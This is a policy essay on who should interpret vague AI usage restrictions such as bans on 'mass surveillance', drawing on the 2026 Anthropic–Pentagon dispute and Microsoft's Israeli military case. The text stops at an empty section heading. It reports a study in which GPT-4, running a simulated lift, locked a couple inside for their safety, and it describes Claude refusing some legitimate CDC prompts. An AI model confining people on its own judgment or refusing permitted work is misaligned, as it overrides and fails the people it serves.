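# Who should hold interpretive authority over ambiguous restrictions on AI use

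## What an unclear use restriction is, and how the question came to court

A use restriction is a term in a contract, licence or policy that forbids certain uses of an AI system. Developers usually list their restrictions in a usage policy, which customers accept as part of the contract. These restrictions tend to be short. One may forbid "mass surveillance", for instance, with no definition of surveillance and no threshold for how many people make it "mass". Interpretive authority is the power to decide whether a particular use, such as matching faces from a street camera against a list of suspects, falls under the ban.

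Who should hold that power became a pressing question in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. They disagreed over two restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute led to two lawsuits and a large public record. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the undisputed facts.

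### Writing a rule, reading it and enforcing it

Writing a restriction, interpreting it and enforcing it are separate powers. The writer chooses the words, the interpreter decides what they mean for a particular use, and the enforcer blocks the request, suspends the account, sues or ends the contract. A party can easily hold the first power without the other two, and Anthropic was roughly in that position. It had drafted the policy, but it had no technical means of enforcing it against the Department, and it could not see the Department's prompts or directly observe how the Department used the model. In daily work, the people typing the prompts interpreted the policy.

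The public argument ran these powers together. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, which would be a sweeping power to enforce. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, wrote in a memorandum that the company had claimed an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of their "red lines", as both sides called the two restrictions. An exception changes the rule for one occasion, and an officer who asks for one has already accepted that the rule forbids what he wants to do. But an officer who is unsure whether the rule applies would probably call Anthropic too, and Anthropic would then be interpreting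 the rule. Michael's worry therefore had some basis, even if the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy itself.

The first reading of a restriction is the interpretation someone acts on when using the AI, before anyone has reviewed it. The final reading is the one that binds the parties once a judge, arbitrator or other decision-maker has settled their dispute. Most uses probably never go past a first reading, because nobody objects or because nobody who might object hears about them.

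One episode in the dispute fell between the two. An Anthropic executive commented to one of the Department's software vendors about the use of Claude in a military operation, and Michael took this as questioning a use that the contract clearly permitted. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described a dispute over whether the prohibitions barred Claude from an ongoing overseas operation. It wrote that this dispute had left the Department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. The California court, discussing what looks like the same episode, could not tell from the record whether the executive had doubted Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the matter, or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department that the company had no objection.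 On that account, the two sides read the restrictions the same way and no one needed to give a final interpretation, but the Department still counted the comment against Anthropic.

### Vague words and ambiguous words

A term is vague when it has clear cases but no exact boundary. Next door is "nearby" and another continent is not, but no exact distance marks the change. A term is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "biweekly" can mean twice a week or every two weeks. "Mass surveillance" is both vague and ambiguous. "Mass" is vague because watching fifty million people plainly qualifies and watching five plainly does not, but no exact number separates the two. "Surveillance" is ambiguous because some readers use it only for gathering information about people, while others also use it for searching and analysing information gathered earlier.

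How to repair the wording depends on whether it is vague or ambiguous. The parties could fix the vagueness of "mass" by agreeing that it begins at a thousand people. That number would not help an analyst who wants to run Claude over a database of a million Americans that the government already owns, because "surveillance" is ambiguous and may not cover running a search at all. Ambiguity is also riskier. Two honest readers of a vague term will agree about most cases and disagree only about borderline ones, but they can sign an agreement containing an ambiguous one with different meanings in mind and find out only when a case comes up.

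### What "mass surveillance" might cover

US surveillance law offers little help in interpreting "mass surveillance." Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, a column for the legal publication Lawfare, pointed out that the phrase is not a term of art in that law and does not match its categories. Wittes supported Anthropic's lawsuit but thought the company's red lines were badly drawn. Some of what "mass surveillance" naturally describes is legal. The Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its door and match their faces against images of known terrorists, and Wittes knew of no law against filming road traffic from aircraft or satellites. Other practices the phrase describes, such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants, would be flagrantly illegal.

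It matters whether "mass surveillance" includes lawful conduct, because the Department was asking for permission to do anything lawful. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February 2026 that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and adding in passing that such surveillance "is illegal". If the term covers only illegal surveillance, a promise to stick to lawful uses already includes the ban, and the two sides had nothing to fight about. Anthropic clearly meant more than that, since Amodei had written to the Department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", an argument that makes sense only if the restriction covers some lawful acts. Parnell's aside is weak evidence of how the Department's lawyers would read a contract, but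 it is consistent with the term being ambiguous and each side using it to mean something different.

Even readers who agree that the restriction reaches some lawful conduct can disagree about which. These four sorts of use are likely to divide them:

| Use | Why the restriction might cover it | Why it might not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying location, purchase or bank records in bulk from companies | The agency ends up with a detailed record of many people whom it does not suspect of anything | Buying a commercial product is neither watching nor intercepting |
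| Americans' messages that an agency picks up while it targets foreigners (incidental collection) | The agency holds Americans' messages in large numbers, whatever it was aiming at | The agency chose each target individually, and no target was American |
| Cameras in public places | They record everyone who passes | The people are in plain view, and the cameras may be protecting a sensitive site |
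| Analysing data that the government already holds | The analysis turns scattered records into a profile of each person | The gathering was over before anyone used the model |

Wittes considered several definitions of the phrase. Tying it to unlawful surveillance fails because that adds nothing to the Department's own position. Another definition would let Claude take part only in communications surveillance that a statute authorises. Claude could then work on the programme under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in which agencies collect the communications of individually chosen foreigners abroad, but not on collection that rests only on a presidential order, Executive Order 12333. Wittes found this clever but too narrow. The statute deals mainly with communications, but a government can also learn a great deal about people from satellite images, banking transactions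 or cameras. For example, a giant DNA database of Americans overseas would be extremely intrusive but would not violate section 702.

His own proposal would forbid covertly gathering bulk data on large numbers of Americans, by any technical means, for intelligence purposes and without a warrant or other legal process. It would not cover analysis, or collection that the government does openly for purposes such as tracking disease. He left analysis out because banning it might stop Claude from studying vaccination patterns, or from working out where American civilians live in an area the military is considering bombing.

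Language models mostly do analysis. Claude is far more likely to sort and connect intercepted messages than to intercept them, so a definition limited to gathering would permit much of what Anthropic's restriction seems aimed at. The brief by the ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties organisations that supported the company in court, is about both how much data the Department and other agencies collect and the dangers that AI tools add. Amodei also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended, which would blur the line between analysis and gathering.

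The wording also varies between documents. The restriction concerned mass surveillance "of Americans". The D.C. Circuit wrote of "mass domestic surveillance" in an April order, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026), and of "domestic surveillance" at the start of its September judgment. The first wording covers an American living in Paris but the other two arguably don't, and the reverse is true for a foreign student in Ohio. Dropping "mass" would also extend the ban to the surveillance of a single suspect. Nobody in the litigation seems to have intended these differences, but a contract drafter who copied the wrong version would change what the contract prohibits.

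"Lethal autonomous warfare" looks clearer but has some of the same problems. Wittes cites the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which says there is no commonly agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Amodei has described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both the selection and the engagement of targets. That description settles the central case, but not whether the restriction covers an automated system that shoots down incoming drones, aims only at machines, and regularly kills people with falling debris. Wittes suspected that this restriction was largely hypothetical for the time being, because the military did not use fully autonomous weapons. He thought real uses were probably already testing the limits of the surveillance restriction.

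### Where a developer can set a limit

A written policy is one of several ways a developer can restrict use. The California court counted three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, and they differ greatly in how much interpretation they leave to users.

The first layer of restriction is training, through which a developer can make a model refuse certain tasks no matter who asks. The D.C. Circuit gave the example of Claude refusing to help make biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a written constitution, whose general principles include respect for individual privacy. At this layer, the developer's interpretation is built into the model before the customer uses it, and the customer encounters it when the model refuses a request.

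The next layer is monitoring and filtering software that runs alongside the model, detects activity the developer considers harmful and sometimes intervenes. Here too the developer decides what the restriction means, though it can revise that interpretation without training a new model. Technical limits like these can misfire. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

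The third layer is contract, which includes the usage policy. A contract's restrictions work only if people read them and choose to comply, so the question of who has authority to interpret them matters most at this layer.

The balance between the layers was unusual in the Pentagon's case. The Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers. Claude Gov keeps some of the training, but its monitoring software only records a risk score for each prompt. The software cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for this work was also looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The policy therefore relied on a distinction between permitted collection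 and prohibited surveillance, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". The Department's link to that contract was indirect, because it used the model on partner companies' platforms and those partners were the ones that had agreed to the policy.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Both restrictions were already in force, and the Department did not treat them as a security problem. Its counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic's facilities for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting.

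The dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. From early December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei argued that Claude was not safe for either use, and offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred.

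On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring the "any lawful use" clause in any contract through which the Department buys AI services. The argument had become public by February, with press reports and an interview Amodei gave to the New York Times.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to exclude suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage sensitive systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions, which, as the court later remarked, would have meant treating the company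 as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, in a statement that also accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and other agencies that depended on it six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Department to designate the company a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

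Two formal designations followed, both dated 3 March. According to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit (2026), one rests on 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the other on 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The negotiations had not quite ended. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei updated contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because challenges under § 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit. The courts issued conflicting rulings. The California court blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave judgment largely for Anthropic on 27 August, while the D.C. Circuit upheld the § 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed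 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, still treated that request as undecided on 20 November and thought it likely to succeed. The California case is on appeal at the Ninth Circuit, where it was open in October according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

In its two lawsuits, Anthropic brought constitutional and statutory claims about what the government may do to a supplier that will not change its terms. It did not claim breach of contract or ask a judge to decide what "mass surveillance" means, and the phrase still has no final interpretation.

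### The candidates

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both sides' positions at the start of her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. Anthropic insisted that the government agree not to use Claude for the two purposes. The Department insisted that it, not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools to perform. Both positions are mainly about who writes the rule, but each also suggests who might interpret it.

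The developer is one candidate for interpreting an unclear restriction. Amodei told the Department that Anthropic's proposals came from knowing how its models behave and where they fail, and that knowledge might also make the developer best placed to say what a restriction was for. The customer is another candidate. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public.

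The other candidates are not parties to the contract. A court can interpret the contract, as it would any other, and Wittes warned Anthropic that it would have to explain its terms to judges far more exactly than it had in public. The parties could instead name a neutral body in advance, such as an arbitrator, a panel of experts or a standing board independent of both. Or lawmakers could settle the question themselves, with a statute or regulation that defines mass surveillance for everyone who sells or buys an AI system.

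## The case for letting the developer decide

Anthropic argued mostly about which uses to forbid and said little about who should interpret the two restrictions once they were in a contract. Its reasons for writing the restrictions can also support letting it interpret them, though some do so more strongly than others.

### Anthropic's argument

One reason to let Anthropic decide was that it knew how its models fail. In an email of 15 January 2026, Amodei assured Michael that this did not mean second-guessing the Department's expertise in running operations. Amodei applied the argument to weapons publicly in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), writing that today's frontier models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the Department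 on reliability, but the Department had not accepted.

Knowing how a model fails would help an interpreter with some questions. Suppose a targeting system proposes each strike and an officer has ten seconds to approve it. Whether the officer really takes part in the decision depends partly on how often the model is wrong and how easy its mistakes are to spot, and the developer may have measured both. This knowledge would help much less with surveillance, because knowing how Claude fails doesn't settle whether buying a million people's location records counts as surveillance.

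The Department has expertise too. It tests each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and it knows how its forces work. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that Michael called Amodei's guardrails "just not workable". He also rejected an attempt to treat defensive weapons differently, writing that "there is no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive ones. If he was right, a developer could draw a line that seems sensible to outsiders but that no officer could apply.

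Amodei also argued that the law is out of date. In his statement, he pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can automatically assemble them into a picture of a person's whole life, for huge numbers of people. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave another example in a court declaration quoted by Just Security. People generally have no expectation of privacy in public places, but AI could combine millions of camera feeds to track a whole population in real time. Amodei told Michael that "all lawful uses" was not an acceptable standard because US law allows domestic surveillance.

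A restriction meant to cover what existing law misses will have almost no effect if its interpreter falls back on that law whenever the wording is unclear. Government lawyers might well do that. The developer probably would not, because it knows which gap it meant to fill. But the parties could get much of the same protection by writing the restriction's purpose into the contract, where any interpreter could use it.

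Anthropic's remaining argument was that a seller may refuse a sale. Amodei accepted that the Department could choose contractors who shared its vision, and said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to its terms. Because it can refuse, the developer has complete control over what it offers until the parties sign. After that, the customer has paid for a product and built its work around it. If the developer then reads a ban more broadly than the customer understood it, it may be taking back something it has already sold. The freedom to refuse a sale is therefore a good argument for letting the developer write restrictions, but not for letting it interpret them. A developer that wants to do both needs a contract clause granting it both powers.

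### How a developer's interpretation takes effect

The simplest method is for the developer to publish its interpretation by adding definitions and examples to its usage policy, and rely on customers to follow them. It can also negotiate exceptions for particular customers, as Anthropic did when it gave the Department a looser policy than its commercial one.

Developers decide some exceptions case by case. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company gave the Israeli government limited emergency support beyond its standard commercial terms after 7 October 2023 to help rescue hostages. It approved some requests and denied others. Reviewing each request gives a developer very precise control over what its rules mean in practice. It also resembles the arrangement Michael objected to when he said the Department would have to call Anthropic in real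 time.

A developer can enforce a restriction without the customer's cooperation by training the model to refuse certain requests, but it cannot always change its interpretation quickly. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once it is running on the Department's systems. Anthropic would have to train a replacement model to impose a new interpretation there, and the Department would test that model before approving it.

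Finally, a developer can suspend a customer's account if the developer or a partner runs the service. Microsoft had that option with Israel's Ministry of Defense because it stored the ministry's data in its own data centres.

### Models as readers of written rules

When a developer trains a model on written rules, the model is the first to interpret them. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced, people write a list of principles. A model then criticises and revises its own answers using a principle, and a model also picks which of two answers fits a principle better. Those choices become training data, so the resulting behaviour depends on both the developer's wording and how a model applied it to thousands of examples.

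In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid letting a human come to harm. When told that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model shut a couple inside to keep them safe. It later released them, reasoning that longer confinement risked more harm than good.

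Their main experiment measured how often models apply the same rule differently. They adapted 56 rules from Claude's published constitution and had five openly available models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each. They scored disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of models that gave each verdict. The score is 0 if all five agree. With base-2 logarithms, a four-to-one split scores about 0.72 and an even split between two verdicts would score 1.

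For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge differed from the rest in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules in more than 85%. One of those two required an answer to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is so vague that disagreement is unsurprising. On average, the models also favored broad interpretations, which lead to more refusals when the rule is a prohibition.

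He and colleagues then tried two remedies on the rules that caused the most disagreement, using a larger set of 5,000 conversations. In one, they told the judges how to interpret the rules, testing twelve strategies adapted from the methods courts use for statutes, such as keeping to the narrow meaning of the words or following the rule's purpose. Judges without this guidance disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five rules tested, though which strategies helped varied by rule.

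The other remedy was to reword the rules. One rule said an answer must "respect" everyone's privacy, independence, reputation, family and property rights. Average disagreement among twelve simulated interpreters fell from 0.345 to 0.096 when "respect" was changed to "not infringe upon". Most people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

These figures are weak evidence of how often Claude would misread a ban on mass surveillance. A single dissenter among the five models is enough to count as disagreement, the models are well behind current ones, and the rules are mostly broad statements of virtue. The rewriting results are more useful to someone drafting a contract, since they suggest that small changes of wording can remove a good deal of disagreement. But He and colleagues warn that a more consistent interpretation may still not be what the rule's writer intended.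 They add that law has appeals and public records of why a rule exists, and that current methods of training models on rules have nothing comparable.

The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 illustrate what a customer can do when a model blocks legitimate work. A public-health agency has good reasons to ask about topics a commercial model might treat as dangerous, though the court record does not show which prompts Claude refused. The agency had no outside body to appeal to, so only Anthropic could fix the problem, and the company said it acted promptly. Still, the problem was only "almost resolved" when Anthropic mentioned it in the emails with Michael, which began in December. Such a delay could matter a great deal during an outbreak.

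The episode offers some support for the developer, although the government's lawyers cited it repeatedly against Anthropic. If a developer interprets a restriction too strictly, the mistake is more likely to be discovered and fixed than if a customer interprets it too loosely. A customer notices a wrongful refusal at once and complains, but when the model does work it should have refused, the people under surveillance may never find out.

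### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The clearest case of a developer enforcing its own interpretation against a military customer comes from Microsoft, which supplied Israel's Ministry of Defense with cloud storage and AI services. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military signals-intelligence agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system reportedly took in millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites intelligence sources as saying that officers had used the stored calls to prepare airstrikes.

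In May 2025 Microsoft announced that an internal and an external review of its work for the Israeli military had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After The Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) announced on 15 August that the law firm Covington & Burling would conduct another review, with help from a technical consultancy. Microsoft also said that its standard terms prohibited the use the newspaper had described.

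The investigators reviewed Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files because, as Microsoft's president, Smith, explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company does not access customers' content in this kind of investigation. The records showed how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access.

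On 25 September, seven weeks after the report, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled specific subscriptions belonging to a unit of the ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. He did not name the unit, and Microsoft declined to say whether it was Unit 8200, according to an Associated Press story carried by SecurityWeek. The ministry had a chance to give Microsoft further information showing that its use complied with the terms. Microsoft continued its other business with the ministry, including cybersecurity work.

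Microsoft hardly had to interpret an unclear term here. If the reports were right, the unit was recording a large part of a civilian population, which is mass surveillance by almost any definition. The harder question was whether a company that only stores and translates the recordings is involved in surveillance. Microsoft's terms avoided that question by prohibiting uses that "facilitate" mass surveillance. Anthropic's restriction, at least as the courts describe it, has no such word, which is partly why it is so difficult to apply to the analysis of data already gathered.

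Even so, Smith's message and the final summary say that the investigation found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's reporting, but neither states that the ministry broke the terms. The Guardian later reported that the inquiry had found a breach, and that Microsoft employees in Israel had not been open with the parent company about how the military used Azure, according to Arab News' *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over spy probe*. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after the investigation, and that the company put the Israeli office under the management of Microsoft France.

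That month the digital-rights group EFF complained that Microsoft had still not disclosed its full findings or explained exactly which services it had suspended. In its final summary, Microsoft says that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. Microsoft also promises stricter checks before national-security contracts, closer oversight of employees' security clearances in some countries, and a way for staff to report misuse anonymously. The summary does not include Covington's report.

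The data seems to have gone elsewhere. Sources told The Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. The ministry reportedly wants to renew its Microsoft contract at the end of 2026, but on a smaller scale.

A developer can act against a state customer in weeks, without going to court, as Microsoft did. But Microsoft acted on facts that journalists had supplied, after its earlier reviews had found nothing. It then heard the customer's side itself and kept most of its reasoning private.

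### Objections to the developer

The Trump administration's main objection was that nobody elected Anthropic. The President accused the company of trying to make the Department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Hegseth wrote that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the fate of the armed forces. Michael described Claude's constitution as an attempt to "impose on Americans their corporate laws" (Fortune, 2026).

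Smith gave the usual reply in his message to Microsoft's employees. He wrote that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and that, like any company, it decides what to offer its customers. A company does not govern anyone by declining to supply surveillance tools, and the state can buy them elsewhere or build its own.

This reply works well for a refusal to sell. It works less well when the developer decides what a contract already in force means, because the customer did not agree to accept whatever meaning the developer later gives it. Amodei's argument about outdated law also makes the objection harder to dismiss. He noted that members of both parties in Congress oppose the warrantless purchase of Americans' data, but Congress has not yet passed a law against it, so Anthropic is making that choice itself when it fills the gap.

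Commercial self-interest is a more practical worry, and it could bias a developer either way. A company may read its restrictions loosely to keep a large customer, or strictly to satisfy its employees and the press. In its defense, Anthropic can point out that it refused the Department's terms while its contract was at stake and, according to Amodei, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Microsoft's record is more mixed. It suspended a military customer, but only after press reports and complaints from employees and shareholders, and if The Guardian is right, the local staff who managed the account had kept information from headquarters. Even if headquarters interprets a restriction honestly, it may depend on a sales office that has strong reasons not to raise the question.

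Customers have interests too. Dellinger notes that Michael held stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, while he was negotiating. This weakens the case for trusting the customer, but it does less to strengthen the case for trusting the developer.

A developer can also change its policy. If the contract refers to whatever policy is currently on the developer's website, a use the customer relied on may become a breach. The parties can prevent this by fixing the text in the contract, and courts put some limits on one-sided discretion. But the developer's interpretation can change even if the text doesn't. Microsoft's promised reforms include periodic reviews of its acceptable-use policies "and their application in light of new information", such as a change in the scope of a project. That is sensible when a project turns into something different from what the customer first described, but it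 means the same words may permit a project one year and forbid it the next.

Michael feared something worse, that a rogue developer might "poison the model" or train it to ignore instructions. The government later conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Any model bought from an outside company carries this risk, and giving the Department sole authority to interpret the contract would not remove it.

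The last objection is that the developer has leverage, since a customer may accept an interpretation it thinks wrong because it cannot do without the system. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Michael acknowledged that the company was "deeply embedded" in the Department and said he wanted several suppliers on identical terms because "I need redundancy". Amodei answered by promising a smooth handover to another supplier, with Claude available for as long as the Department required. His later statement, *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered the models at nominal cost during the transition.

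A customer that can easily switch suppliers has little to fear from this kind of leverage, but the developer's interpretation then does less to protect anyone. After Microsoft disabled the Israeli services, a senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the decision was not harming the military's operations. The source had an obvious reason to play down the damage, but if the data did move to Amazon, Microsoft mainly ended its own part in the surveillance. A developer's interpretation is most likely to stop a forbidden use when the customer has no other supplier, which is also when the customer has the strongest grounds for refusing to let the developer decide alone.

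## The case for letting the customer decide

The Department of War dealt with its dependence on AI suppliers by demanding the same term from all of them. Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 gave senior Pentagon leaders, combatant commanders and agency heads 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services. The instruction came under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

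The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, draws attention to another instruction in the memorandum, to "utilize models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She thinks this can reasonably be taken to cover a supplier's technical safeguards as well as its contract terms. Hegseth also put speed first, on the view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the effort to make models reliably do what people intend.)

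Under an "any lawful use" clause, an analyst has to ask only whether a search is legal, not whether it counts as mass surveillance. The Department's own lawyers are the first to answer that question, so the clause implicitly gives the customer a good deal of interpretive authority.

### The Pentagon's argument

Part of the Pentagon's case is about accountability. Michael complained that a company can't sell AI to the Department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things", according to Fortune's *Emil Michael the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by Fox News that operational control belongs to the President and the Department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but argues that it can't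 expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Voters can remove a President whose officials misuse AI, and Congress can summon those officials, but nobody can vote out Amodei. That is a good reason for officials to decide how the country fights, but a weaker reason to let them interpret a promise they have already made. Officials exercise their authority when they sign a contract that bans a use, and holding them to the ban doesn't put the seller in charge of a war.

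Accountability also requires that the public can find out what officials decided, because voters can hardly punish them for a secret interpretation. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, notes that the executive branch has never published its legal grounds for buying Americans' data without a warrant. Members of Congress have asked to see them for years, and no independent court has ruled on the practice.

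Michael's favourite argument was that nobody can list the exceptions in advance. A Pentagon official made the same point to Semafor: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." Michael took over the Department's AI work in August 2025, examined Anthropic's contracts and decided that the terms were too restrictive. He then spent three months putting scenarios to the company. In a podcast interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he recalled that Anthropic offered exceptions for a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm. He concluded that exceptions would never be enough, because "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for.

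This argument is relevant to interpretation because cases will arise under any contract that its drafters didn't foresee, and a soldier facing one can't reopen the negotiations. But Anthropic couldn't foresee every future form of surveillance either, which is a reason to forbid it in general terms. If the customer alone decides the unforeseen cases, it can decide all of them in its own favour.

Michael's examples were also unusually easy. Besides the missile, he asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers, and probably very few people would. A ban with an exception for defence against incoming missiles and drones would have permitted both, although Michael had told Amodei that the Department recognised no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Surveillance questions are also less urgent, since an agency that plans to analyse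 the bank records of a million Americans can usually wait a week for an answer.

The Pentagon also argues that a supplier's doubts are dangerous in themselves. Michael wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". Thayer's institute told the D.C. Circuit that a supplier who can withhold, alter or put conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander who plans an attack around a tool needs to know that it will work, and a supplier can upset the plan just as badly even if it is right about the contract.

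By the D.C. Circuit hearing in May 2026, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued instead that Claude's "guardrails have caused the AI model to fail in real time", SpaceWar reported. She also warned of red lines in the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

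Those worries are about training, and interpretive authority over the contract would do little to address them. If Anthropic has trained a model to refuse a task, the model will probably refuse it whatever the Department's lawyers think the usage policy means. Testing before deployment is a better protection. The contract matters more for the companies whose platforms carried Claude. Anthropic's policy bound them, and one might have held back a service because it feared a breach. Letting the Department interpret the policy first would remove that danger.

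### The missile hypothetical

Michael tested Anthropic's position in early December 2025 by asking whether the company would refuse to help, because of its ban on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could help stop them.

Accounts of the answer differ. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) cites people familiar with the administration, who said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence. An Anthropic spokesman called the administration's version "patently false" and said every draft of the company's contract language would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Amodei told the Pentagon again on 24 February that Claude could be used to automate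 missile defence.

The court record doesn't settle who was right. Michael's declaration about having to call Anthropic in real time probably describes the same exchange. The passage the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted is about exceptions to the red lines in general and doesn't mention missiles. The judge took it to mean that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions.

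On a podcast, Michael recalled Anthropic agreeing to an exception for the missile, which is closer to the company's version than to the one from the administration's side. Both versions may be partly true. Amodei could have offered to exempt missile defence and also asked Michael to call about anything the contract didn't cover. Michael would then have had a fair complaint about the unforeseen cases, but not about the missile.

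Michael describes a missile attack in which the military has 90 seconds to respond and a human operator may be unable to make out the target by eye. That is too little time to call the supplier or consult a judge, so in combat the customer has to interpret the restriction first, though its interpretation need not be final. After the military has shot the missile down, the parties have plenty of time to work out whether the contract allowed it and what the contract should allow next time.

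### The question about an overseas operation

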